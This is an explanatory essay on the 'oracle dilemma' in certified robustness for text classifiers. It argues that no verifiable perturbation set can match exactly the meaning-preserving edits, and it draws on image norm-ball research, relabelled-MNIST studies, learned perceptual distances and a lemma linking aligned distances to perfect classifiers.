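# The oracle dilemma: specifying meaning-preserving edits for robustness certificates on text

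## What a robustness certificate for text promises

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model gives the same output for every input in a stated set. For text, the set normally consists of edited versions of one original, such as the same sentence with some words swapped for synonyms or with up to three typing errors. Researchers first produced such proofs for language in 2019, using methods from image recognition. The oracle dilemma is an argument that these proofs have a limit that better proof methods will not remove. People would like a certificate to cover every edit that preserves meaning, but the argument holds that nobody can specify that set without a judge of meaning as capable as the model under test. It concludes that any set simple enough for a proof will miss some harmless rewordings, include some edits that change the meaning, or both.

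### Text classifiers and adversarial edits

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list. The usual test case is a sentiment classifier, which labels a film review "positive" or "negative". Most classifiers are neural networks. The network turns each word into a list of numbers (a word vector), passes these vectors through several layers of arithmetic to compute a score for each label, and returns the label with the highest score. Training automatically adjusts the arithmetic until the network's labels mostly match those that people gave to thousands of example reviews. We write x for a text and f(x) for the label that the classifier f returns. If x is the review "The plot is good.", a working sentiment classifier returns f(x) = positive.

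An adversarial edit is a change an attacker makes to a text so that a classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would label it as before. The change can be as small as one letter. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained a sentiment classifier that correctly labelled "you've seen them a million times" as negative, but labelled it positive when "seen" was changed to "sern".

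They found that flip by trying every combination of typos they allowed, replacing up to three characters per sentence with neighbours on an American keyboard. This short sentence alone has 2,951 such variants. HotFlip, a standard program that searches for damaging edits, had missed the flip. One of their classifiers, which they had trained on adversarial examples as a defence, got 74.9% of test sentences right when HotFlip attacked it, but only 25.8% when they checked every variant.

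As texts get longer, checking every variant soon becomes impossible, so a guarantee needs a proof. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets every word of a film review change to a similar word, which gives the median review in the data 10<sup>31</sup> variants.

### The statement and how to prove it

Take an original text x and a set S(x) of altered versions of it, the perturbation set. A certificate states:

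> for every x′ in S(x), f(x′) = f(x).

S(x) is the formal part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. Papers define S(x) differently. The certificate in *CluCERT* (2025) covers every text that differs from x in at most d tokens (words or pieces of words), and the goal is to certify a large d. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) allows the attacker to replace words with entries from a fixed synonym table.

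The formula guarantees a constant answer, but not necessarily a correct one. A classifier that labels "The plot is good." negative, and keeps that label under every edit in S(x), satisfies the formula. Ye and colleagues therefore also require the label to be correct, and report "certified accuracy", the share of test texts that meet both conditions.

One way to prove the statement is to propagate bounds through the network. Suppose "good" may become "fine" or "decent", and the first number in the word vectors of these three words is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Whichever word the attacker picks, that number lies between 0.5 and 0.9. If the next step doubles it and subtracts 0.4, the result lies between 0.6 and 1.4. The verifier, the program that carries out the proof, does this for every number in every layer until it has a lowest and a highest possible score for each label. If the lowest score for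 "positive" exceeds the highest score for "negative", no permitted swap can change the answer. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The ranges come out too wide because they also include combinations of numbers that belong to no actual word. The method may therefore fail to certify a robust classifier, but it will not certify a fragile one. Jia and colleagues trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow, and reached 75% accuracy on film reviews under adversarially chosen word swaps, compared with 8% under normal training.

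Randomized smoothing classifies a text by majority vote. The method makes many copies of the text, replaces words in each copy with randomly chosen near neighbours, runs the classifier on every copy, and returns the most common label. If an attacker swaps "good" for "fine", the random copies of the two sentences still overlap heavily, which limits how much the vote shares can change. Ye and colleagues compute the largest possible change, q, from the word lists alone. They issue a certificate when the winner leads the runner-up by more than 2q, since the attacker might take q from one label and give it to the other. If 90% of votes are for "positive", 10% are for "negative" and q is 30 percentage points, the lead of 80 exceeds 60 and the certificate holds. If q were 45, the lead would have to exceed 90, so there would be no certificate. Because the votes come from a sample, the proof has a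 small chance of error that the user sets in advance (1%, for example), and it covers the voting classifier, not the underlying network. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it can be used on models such as BERT, a widely used language model at the time. BERT scored 91% on film reviews, but 20.1% after an attack program edited them. The smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 87.35%.

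### Which edits ought to count

Each of these proofs starts with S(x), which somebody has defined by a word list or a rule. The proofs don't show that S(x) is the right set. Judging that requires a standard for what an edit may change.

One standard is whether an edit leaves the correct label unchanged. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, assume a labelling oracle, an idealised source that gives the true label of any input. They worked on images and approximated the oracle with a panel of people, counting a label as changed when at least 70% of the panel agreed on a new one. Definitions of adversarial inputs still rely on a similar oracle. For example, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts an alteration as adversarial only if the true labelling function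 gives the same label before and after. Let L(x) be the set of label-preserving edits of x, meaning all altered versions of x that have the same correct label as x.

The other standard is meaning. Let M(x) be the set of all altered versions that say the same thing as x, the meaning-preserving edits. The two sets come apart even for the short review:

| Altered version of "The plot is good." | Same meaning, in M(x) | Same label, in L(x) |
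|---|---|---|
| Good plot. | yes | yes |
| The acting is good. | no | yes |
| The plot is bad. | no | no |

For sentiment, it is reasonable to suppose that M(x) lies inside L(x), since two sentences with the same meaning express the same verdict. This does not hold for every task. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) also notes that an edit that changes the meaning may or may not change the label.

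Morris and colleagues also explain why text needs a standard of meaning. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that nobody sees a difference, but two different strings of words can always be told apart, so "too small to notice" has no clear counterpart in text. They instead ask people to rate, on a five-point scale, whether an edit preserves the meaning, and they accept the edit if the average rating is at least 4. In practice, the boundary of M(x) is therefore imprecise and depends on who is asked and what threshold is chosen.

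A small perturbation set for the review might allow "plot" to become "storyline" or "scheme", and "good" to become "fine" or "decent". Including the original words, this gives nine sentences, few enough to check by hand. The set is too narrow because it leaves out some meaning-preserving edits, such as "Good plot." It is also too broad because it contains some meaning-changing edits, such as "The scheme is good.", which praises a plan and not a story.

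Each fault exposes the user to a different kind of error. A sensitivity error occurs when the classifier changes its output although the correct label has not changed, for instance by labelling "Good plot." negative. The nine-sentence certificate does not rule this out. An invariance error occurs when the classifier keeps its output although the correct label has changed, for instance by labelling "The plot is bad." positive. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, apply both definitions to text and call the errors "fickle" and "obstinate". In their example, a BERT model predicts whether two questions about analog and digital systems are duplicates. When one question asked for the "sameness" of the systems instead of the difference, the model still predicted "duplicate" with 97.6% confidence.

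If the set of permitted edits is too broad, a certificate can prove that the classifier makes an error. Suppose the set allows "bad" to replace "good", and the classifier correctly labels "The plot is good." positive. A certificate over that set then proves that the classifier also labels "The plot is bad." positive. Such a set is plausible because *CluCERT* defines its certificate by a plain token count, which puts the two sentences one token apart. Including "The scheme is good." does no harm in this task, because its label stays positive. A set that is too broad forces invariance errors only where it includes texts outside L(x).

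### The dilemma in four premises

With these terms the argument is short.

1. A certificate speaks only about its perturbation set.
2. To mean what its users take it to mean, that set must contain the meaning-preserving edits and nothing else: S(x) = M(x).
3. Deciding exactly which edits belong in M(x) takes a judge as capable as the model itself.
4. A perturbation set that a verifier can handle contains no such judge.

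So S(x) and M(x) will differ for at least some texts. When they do, S(x) is too narrow because it leaves out an edit that preserves the meaning, too broad because it includes an edit that changes the meaning, or both, as with the nine sentences.

Premise 1 restates the definition, but it is easy to forget because the sets have everyday names. Huang and colleagues state that their specification does not cover paraphrase attacks. The label "robust to typos" is less clear, because "typos" can mean different edits in different studies. *perturber* (2026), a software catalogue of 68 edits meant to preserve meaning, addresses this confusion. In *SoK*, a review of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) write that certificates typically fail because a valid proof covers the wrong set, which they call "a specification problem before it is a verification problem".

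Premise 2, a claim about users, is more open to dispute. The case for it is strongest where a request must be recognised however it is worded. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of proposed laws that would require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine when a user asks. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" call for the same answer, as do countless other wordings, and a certificate that covers only some of them leaves the operator at risk of breaking such a law on the rest. But not every user needs a certificate that covers every wording. Kekatos and colleagues themselves set a different condition, that S(x) should be the set an adversary actually uses. An adversary may use only a small part of M(x), or ignore meaning altogether.

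An example for premise 3 is the edited sentence "The plot is good for a nap," which keeps all the original words in their original order but reverses the verdict. To recognize the reversal, a judge must understand that a film that puts people to sleep has failed, which is the kind of understanding a sentiment classifier is meant to supply. Tramèr and colleagues prove a similar result for labels, that a distance which always places inputs with the same label as x nearer to x than inputs with another label is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Their proof concerns L(x), while premise 3 concerns M(x), so applying the result to the premise requires a separate argument.

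Premise 4 describes what verifiers take as input. Jia and colleagues choose their word swaps so that the result is "likely" to keep its label, and Ye and colleagues write only that readers are "expected" to find the same meaning throughout S(x). Neither proof establishes the assumption. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) is more explicit. It requires the user to supply two finite lists, one of edits that preserve the meaning and one of edits that change it, and the verifier then only does arithmetic on those lists. If a language model judged each edit instead, the verifier would have to establish how both that model and the original one behave on every possible text. Kekatos and colleagues still describe the static verification of a whole system that contains even one large language model as impractical at present. Premise 4 therefore has weaker support than premise 3,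 because it rests on the current state of the tools rather than on a theorem.

The argument for text seems to have no canonical statement, so a reader has to assemble it from two bodies of work. The distinction between meaning and label comes from research on attacks against text models, as does the observation that text has no natural equivalent of an invisible change to an image. The formal core comes from research on images. Tramèr and colleagues note that the broadest definition of an adversarial example there refers directly to the oracle, and that researchers found this definition so hard to work with that they settled for considering only inputs within a fixed numerical distance of the original, a set known as a norm ball.

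## The precedent in image recognition: certificates over norm balls

Researchers certified image classifiers before text classifiers, and they usually used a norm ball as the perturbation set. Its definition is short and exact, but it refers only to pixel values, not to what the picture shows. Images are a fairly clean test of the oracle dilemma because the proofs are sound and anyone can look at a picture from the set and judge whether the label still fits.

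### Three ways to measure a change

A computer stores a grey image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Take an image of four pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), and an altered version, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). The differences are 0, 0.3, −0.4 and 0. A norm turns this list of differences into a single number for the size of the change. Three are common:

- The l0 norm counts the pixels that changed, here 2. (Strictly speaking it is a count and not a norm.)
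- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, here √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The l∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.4.

The norm ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image x + δ where δ, the list of differences, has size at most ε. The altered image above lies inside the l∞ ball of radius 0.4 around the original, but outside the l2 ball of the same radius. In an l∞ ball, every pixel can change at once, as long as none changes by more than ε.

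Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace how the norm ball became standard. Szegedy and colleagues had shown in 2013 that a change too small to see could make a good image classifier fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then used the ball to get around a shortage of labels. If changes below a certain size never alter the class, every image in the ball has the same label as the original, so researchers can score a classifier on images that nobody has labelled. They meant this as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones.

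Norm balls also suit the proof methods. An l∞ ball gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value, and bound propagation starts from these bounds. For l2 balls, a verifier can use the network's Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. If L is 1 and the winning score leads every other score by more than 2ε, no change of size ε can alter the label.

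### What attackers do instead

Gilmer and colleagues looked at well over fifty papers on defences and asked which real attackers would stay within a norm ball. They sorted attackers by "action space", the inputs an attacker is free to submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may do | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Alter a given input so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
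| Content-preserving perturbation | Alter a given input freely, as long as its content survives | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
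| Unconstrained input | Submit anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A norm ball comes closest to the top row, the only one for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no product or service under a plausible threat. Subtlety often helps attackers, but they can usually do without it. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping. The defence papers often imagined an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier and works every time.

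Even if an attacker did need to stay invisible, a norm would be a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but for most images it is a large change in every norm. For example, a row of stripes, (0, 1, 0, 1), becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), so all four pixels change by the maximum amount. Gilmer and colleagues reprint a set of pictures by Wang and Bovik that all lie at the same l2 distance from one photograph, yet some look nearly identical to it and others dramatically different. A ball wide enough to include the one-pixel shift therefore also includes pictures that nobody would mistake for the original.

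Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The best defence at the time, by Madry and colleagues, was a classifier trained to withstand l∞ changes of up to 0.3, and nobody had broken it within that ball. Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels at least a couple of pixels away from the pen stroke, so each digit stayed legible. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle, typically took six tries to cause an error. Training on a larger ball would not have helped much, because a ball big enough to contain the altered backgrounds would also contain images of other digits.

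### Digits that people relabelled

The background attack exploits a ball that is too narrow. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether the balls already in use were also too broad. They worked on MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had built classifiers that were robust over balls of substantial size. They tried to alter a digit as little as possible, staying inside the ball, until people read it as a different digit.

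For the l0 norm, their program began with a test image, such as an 8, and collected every training image with another label. It rotated these by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, slanted them by up to 20% and resized them by up to 50%, none of which normally changes what digit a person sees. It then picked the resulting image that differed from the 8 in the fewest pixels, perhaps a 3. Many of the differing pixels weren't needed to change the digit, so the program grouped the differing pixels into clusters, pasted different combinations of clusters onto the 8, and used a generative network (one that has learned what each digit looks like) to find the combination that made the most convincing 3. This pruning halved the size of the change on average.

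The l∞ version was simpler. The program chose a target that resembled the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moved every pixel towards the target's value by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled the results. Each saw 100 digits, half of them untouched. An attack counted as successful if it met the 70% rule for a changed label. All evaluators gave the same label to 98 out of 100 untouched digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. Carelessness therefore cannot explain the following shares of changed labels.

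| Limit on the change | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| l0 (successful examples changed about 26 of 784 pixels) | 55% | – |
| l∞, at most 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l∞, at most 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The percentages depend on the attacker's skill, as the gap between 37% and 88% shows, and do not measure what fraction of the ball is relabelled digits. But a certificate covers every image in the ball, so a single relabelled digit is enough to put its guarantee in doubt.

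In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a classifier with a certificate for the l∞ ball of radius 0.4, which proved that it would classify at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change within that ball. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their 100 program-made examples, and it returned the original label for 96% of them. It matched the new labels people gave for only 63% (the introduction to Tramèr and colleagues' paper gives 60%). On the handmade examples it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. We would expect the same scores from a classifier that never changes its answer, since people relabelled 37% of the program-made examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

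There was no mistake in the proof. Write y for the label of the test image x, and O for the label that people give. For 87% of test images, Zhang and colleagues had proved:

> f(x + δ) = y for every δ with l∞ size at most 0.4.

A user wants something else:

> f(x + δ) = O(x + δ) for every such δ.

The two statements are equivalent only if people would still answer y everywhere in the ball. Choosing the radius introduces this assumption, and the proof does not address it. If the assumption fails for a certified image, the proof guarantees an error, as it did for the film review with "bad" in place of "good".

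The radius of 0.4 was also very large. At 0.5, an attacker could turn any digit into the same grey square, since every pixel value is within 0.5 of middle grey. No classifier could then have a certificate for both a 3 and an 8, because the grey square would have to receive both labels. Certifying ever larger radii had become a standard benchmark on MNIST, and those radii were close to the size at which certificates for different digits contradict each other.

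Ordinary testing gave no warning of the problem, and Tramèr and colleagues use a small mathematical model to explain how this can happen. In essence, the model represents each image by two numbers. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is +1 or −1. In general its sign has almost nothing to do with the label, but in a tidied-up data set the two signs nearly always match. A classifier that uses only the second number will score close to 100% on this data set. No l∞ change smaller than 1 can flip its answer, so it would qualify for a certificate at radius 0.99. Yet changing the first number by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the true label without changing the classifier's answer, so an attacker can make the classifier wrong on every input. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels works like this in MNIST. It should have very little to do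 with whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts this fairly well, and small changes to each pixel don't disturb it.

### The side effects of training for a larger ball

A classifier normally has to be trained for robustness before anyone can certify it, and Tramèr and colleagues found that this training increased invariance errors. They trained MNIST classifiers against l∞ attacks of increasing size, up to 0.4, and tested them on the digits that people had relabelled. Classifiers trained with larger balls agreed with people less often. Even those trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended classifier.

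The training helped only up to the chosen radius, but its harm extended further. A classifier trained at radius 0.3 kept 92% accuracy against ordinary attacks of size 0.3 but only 7% against attacks of size 0.4. A classifier trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy against ordinary attacks of size 0.3, and it also did worse than an undefended one on relabelled digits at 0.3 and above.

Comparing finished defences showed the same pattern. On the l0 examples that people had relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label 80% of the time, while two of the defences that best withstood l0 attacks gave it 38% and 47% of the time. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped somewhat, because a classifier that must recognise a digit in any position relies less on accidental regularities such as total brightness. Classifiers trained against large changes still did worse than the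 undefended one.

All these measurements come from one data set of small, centred digits, so they are limited evidence about photographs. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off wherever the object is small in the frame. They replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of l2 size 19, and then added invisible random noise of the same size to the original. A classifier with a fixed l2 radius would have to ignore both changes or risk reacting to both. When they wrote, nobody could train a photograph classifier that was robust over a ball nearly that large, so the problem was still a prediction for photographs.

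### The case for small balls

Defenders of norm balls can accept all of this and choose a smaller radius. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, describe low-magnitude norm balls as a "crucial subset" of adversarial attacks. They work with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the usual l∞ radius is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. Changes this small are invisible, so they cannot change a picture's true label. At 16/255 some altered pictures start to look like another class, and at 32/255 many do.

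With a tiny radius, then, the ball lies inside L(x), the set of label-preserving edits, and the certificate cannot force an invariance error. It proves that the classifier meets a necessary condition for robustness, since a classifier that fails on invisible changes is not robust, whatever the right perturbation set may be. The condition has also been hard to meet. Addepalli and colleagues tested four standard defences trained at 8/255, and strong attacks within that radius reduced their accuracy from between 80% and 84% to between 48% and 50%. A test that exposes so many failures and gives different laboratories comparable scores is worth having even if no attacker follows its rules. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique by Gilmer and colleagues, makes a similar point in a footnote to it, defending work on small changes as basic research that may later have implications for security.

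The conflict returns at larger radii. In one example from Addepalli and colleagues, an attack of size 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer, but standard training still uses the label "frog". When they raised the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255, the accuracy of one common training method on unaltered photographs fell from 81% to 65%. Their own method relaxes the requirement to keep the original label for pictures that may have changed class. Asking people to label every picture during training would cost too much, so the method uses the prediction of the classifier being trained instead. They still keep the norm ball as the outer limit because they accept the result of Tramèr and colleagues on how hard it would be to build a better distance.

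The argument from necessity is sound for the certificate, but it doesn't settle whether training for the certificate is worthwhile. The MNIST classifiers trained at radii below 0.1 had already become worse at detecting real changes. Gilmer and colleagues add that many defences increase errors on ordinary images, which makes classifiers more vulnerable to the simplest attacker, who submits unaltered pictures until one is misclassified. They also report that, contrary to the original hope, the best solutions to the toy problem do not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. A small-ball certificate is therefore true, but it leaves out nearly everything a real attacker would do, and its value depends on what the classifier lost in training for it.

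### Distances learned from data

Another option is to keep the ball but use a different distance. If pixel differences don't match what people see, perhaps a neural network can learn a distance that does. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) used a measure called LPIPS, which is the l2 distance between the activations that two images produce across all layers of an image-recognition network.

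They tested whether LPIPS distance tracks the differences people notice. Participants saw an original and an altered image for one second each, a quarter-second apart, and said whether the two were the same. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers. The average LPIPS distance for a kind of attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. This correlation is between averages over groups of images, so the LPIPS distance for a single pair can still be far off.

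Training against attacks within an LPIPS ball protected classifiers against a much broader range of attacks than training within a norm ball. Laidlaw and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs from 100 classes and counted an image as correct only if the classifier withstood five different attacks on it, including warping and recolouring. Accuracy on this test was 0.5% after l∞ training, 12.3% after l2 training and 32.5% after LPIPS training, although LPIPS training included none of the five attacks. This is good evidence that the choice of distance matters. But the LPIPS-trained classifier's accuracy fell to 2.4% against the strongest attack within an LPIPS ball, and it was 73% on unaltered images, compared with 89% after normal training. The classifier also has no certificate, because finding the worst image in an LPIPS ball exactly is intractable.

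The 32.5% came from a version in which the classifier measured distances with its own layers. The network being trained therefore helped determine which images counted as close, and the set of images it was meant to withstand changed as it learned. Gilmer and colleagues had anticipated this problem two years earlier. They wanted better measures of whether an edit preserves content, but noted that some of the best available ones relied on deep networks, the same methods whose robustness the measures were supposed to test.

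Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learned the perturbation set itself. They collected pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other, such as the same scene under different lighting, and trained a generator g that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered image. The perturbation set is then

> S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

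This defines the norm ball over the control settings z instead of the pixels. Methods for l2 balls, including randomized smoothing, can therefore certify a classifier against fog, blur or a change of lighting, for which nobody could write a formula. On blurred, foggy and otherwise degraded photographs, a classifier trained against the worst images in the learned set reached 66% accuracy at a medium radius, compared with 37% for one simply trained on degraded examples.

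A certificate of this kind covers whatever the generator produces, and Wong and Kolter concede that such a set lacks the mathematical rigour of earlier ones. They propose two checks. For each real altered image, the set should contain a close match, and the generator should be reasonably likely to produce it. Both checks can reveal gaps in the set, but neither directly tests whether it includes images with a different label. A set containing every possible image would pass the first check perfectly. As an example of how to measure closeness, they give mean squared error, which is a rescaled form of the squared l2 distance.

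A user might accept a network as the judge of similarity if it were reliable under attack. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested DreamSim, then the leading learned measure, on choosing which of two variants is more similar to a reference picture. DreamSim agreed with people in 96% of cases. After an attack of l2 size 0.5 on the reference picture, agreement fell to 46%, and at size 2.0 it was below 1%. Under attack, DreamSim placed pictures that look identical as far apart as pictures of different things. Addepalli and colleagues found a related weakness in LPIPS. With its standard network, LPIPS could not separate changes that alter the human label from changes that don't, but it could with an adversarially trained network.

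Ghazanfari and colleagues then built a replacement for DreamSim by training a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to imitate it. This guarantees that changing one picture by an l2 distance of ε moves the measured similarity by at most ε. Agreement with people on unaltered pictures dropped to between 83% and 86%, depending on the training settings. For the version at 83%, they could certify a correct answer in 66% of cases for changes of size up to 0.14, and in 23% for changes up to 0.42. The guarantee covers an l2 ball, the same set that the learned distance was supposed to replace. Learned distances have brought the sets closer to human vision, but anyone who uses one still has to trust a network outside a small norm ball.

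### Why text has no tiny radius

The strongest defence of norm balls for images depends on shrinking the radius until nobody could object to anything in the ball. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so a change can always be made smaller. Text consists of separate symbols, and the smallest possible edit replaces, inserts or deletes one of them. Changing a single letter turns "The refund is now available" into "The refund is not available". The closest analogue of an l0 ball is a token-count set like the one in *CluCERT*, which already contains reversals of meaning at d = 1, the smallest radius that allows any edit.

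A certificate over such a set can therefore be too broad at every radius, whereas the digit classifier's certificate was too broad only because its radius was large. It is also too narrow, because a harmless paraphrase may change every word. A synonym table can exclude "not" as a substitute for "now", but someone has to judge each entry, and the answer may depend on the sentence.

The nearest textual equivalent of an invisible change is a swap between characters that look alike. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most typefaces, but computers store it under a different code. An attacker can also insert zero-width characters between letters without any visible effect. The classifier then receives a different sequence of symbols, although the sentence looks unchanged to a reader. A perturbation set that allows only these edits would be about as uncontroversial as the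 ball of radius 8/255, with rare exceptions such as web addresses, where a look-alike letter can lead to a different site. But it would exclude every visible edit, including all synonyms and paraphrases.

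## Why an exact measure of sameness would already solve the task

A certificate could cover synonyms and paraphrases by using a distance that places harmless rewordings close to the original text and reversals of the verdict far away. Premise 3 of the dilemma implies that an exact distance of this kind requires a judge as capable as the model. Tramèr and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect for labels, with a very short proof, but it helps much less with meanings.

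### Aligned distances

O(x) denotes the label the labelling oracle gives to x. Some inputs, such as a scribble among handwritten digits, have no correct label. For these, Tramèr and colleagues let the oracle return a "garbage" label, written ⊥. In the sentiment task, the fragment "The plot is." would get ⊥.

A distance assigns a number dist(x, x′) to any two inputs. It is aligned with the oracle if, for every x, every x₁ with the same label as x and every x₂ with a different label,

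> dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

A distance is aligned only if every review is closer to all reviews of the same sentiment than to any review of the opposite sentiment. For example, every positive review must be closer to "The plot is good." than any negative review is.

One exception at x also means that every ball around x either leaves out a label-preserving edit or includes a label-changing one. Suppose x₁ has the same label as x and x₂ does not, but x₁ is at least as far from x as x₂ is. If the ball's radius ε is smaller than dist(x, x₁), the ball leaves out x₁. Otherwise, ε ≥ dist(x, x₁) ≥ dist(x, x₂), so the ball contains x₂.

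For example, suppose we measure the difference between two sentences by counting word edits (words inserted, deleted or replaced). "The plot is good." is then one edit away from "The plot is not good." and two away from "The story is enjoyable."

| Radius in word edits | "The story is enjoyable." (positive) | "The plot is not good." (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | left out | left out |
| 1 | left out | included |
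| 2 or more | included | included |

No radius includes the positive sentence and excludes the negative one, and a radius of 1 includes only the negative one. Chen and colleagues describe the same misalignment for word swaps, where replacing several words with synonyms can move a sentence farther from the original than replacing one word with an antonym.

The proof uses only the order in which the distance ranks the two edits, so it applies to any single score with a cut-off. Programs that attack text classifiers usually rely on such a score. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the program accepts an edit only if the new list points in nearly the same direction as the old one (a high "cosine similarity"). Chen and colleagues warn that edits within this limit may still change the meaning. If a harmful edit scores as well as a harmless one, no limit can accept the harmless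 edit and reject the harmful one. Choosing a different limit for each text doesn't help, because both edits are to the same text x.

The same reasoning applies to meanings. "Good plot." is three word edits away from "The plot is good.", while "The plot is bad." is one edit away, so no ball of word edits equals M(x) either.

But the ball argument doesn't apply to sets defined by a list or a rule. A synonym table that allows "story" for "plot" and "enjoyable" for "good" produces a set of four sentences from "The plot is good." The set includes "The story is enjoyable." and excludes "The plot is not good." We need a stronger result to show that lists can't be exact either.

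### From an aligned distance to a perfect classifier and back

Tramèr and colleagues show in Lemma 4 that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, one with f(x) = O(x) for every input x. This means that anyone who has one can build the other with almost no further work.

Start with an aligned distance and collect one labelled example of each class. For sentiment, two reviews are enough, such as "The plot is good." (positive) and "I want my money back." (negative). Now take a review that nobody has labelled, say "Two hours flew by." Its true label is positive, although we don't know that yet. Put the new review in the role of x in the definition. The positive example has the same label as x and the negative example does not, so the definition guarantees

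> dist("Two hours flew by.", "The plot is good.") < dist("Two hours flew by.", "I want my money back.").

We measure both distances, find that the positive example is nearer and return its label, which is correct. With ten digits we would need ten examples. Exactly one of them has the same label as the new image, and the definition guarantees that it is the nearest. To recognise garbage as well, we add one example of garbage. (The published proof gets to this point through limits of infinite sequences, but it doesn't need them, because the definition already contains the inequality.)

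In the other direction, start with a perfect classifier f and define

> dist(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise.

Two inputs are at distance 0 if they have the same label and at distance 1 if they don't. Since 0 is less than 1, the distance is aligned. The ball of radius ½ around x contains exactly the texts with the same label as x, so it equals L(x).

The 0–1 distance also shows how to extend the lemma to lists and rules. The nearest-neighbour classifier only needs a reliable label judge, meaning a person, rule or model that decides whether two texts have the same correct label. Suppose somebody writes down L(x) exactly for every x, as a ball, a word list or a set of rules. We can then tell whether x′ has the same label as x by checking whether x′ is in L(x), so the definition of the sets is itself a label judge. With one labelled example per class, it classifies every text correctly.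 A list may still be exact for a single sentence that somebody has checked by hand, but the lemma rules out an easily computed recipe that is exact for every sentence.

An ordinary certificate is a local guarantee about one text and its variants, but a certificate over such sets would not be local. If S(x) = L(x), a certificate for one correctly classified positive review proves that the classifier is right about every possible positive review. Adding a certificate for one correctly classified negative review proves that the classifier is right about every text that has a label.

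An aligned distance is still possible for some tasks. If the task is to decide whether a text contains a numeral, a perfect classifier and an aligned distance each take one line of code. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that we cannot hope for such a distance "in general", but that conclusion also assumes that perfect classifiers for tasks like recognising objects are out of reach. Few people would dispute that assumption. If it holds, the lemma sets a higher standard for the judge than premise 3 does, because the lemma compares the judge with a classifier that never errs, while the premise compares it with the model under test. Premise 3 therefore understates how good the judge must be for exact label sets.

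### Distances that are nearly aligned

The proof of Lemma 4 requires every comparison to be correct. A distance that misplaces one review in a million is misaligned, and the lemma does not show how hard such a distance would be to build. All real measures have some errors, so the approximate case matters more in practice. Older work on learning from similarities covers part of that case.

Balcan and Blum (2006), in *On a Theory of Learning with Similarity Functions*, considered scores between −1 and 1 for tasks with two labels. They did not require the score to be right about every pair. They required only that most inputs be more similar, on average, to random inputs with their own label than to random inputs with the other label, by a margin of at least γ. A simple method then works. Draw some labelled examples of each kind, and give a new input the label whose examples resemble it more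 on average. If the condition fails for a share η of inputs, then

> (4/γ²) · ln(2/δ)

examples of each label are enough to keep the error rate at or below η + δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 369 examples of each label.

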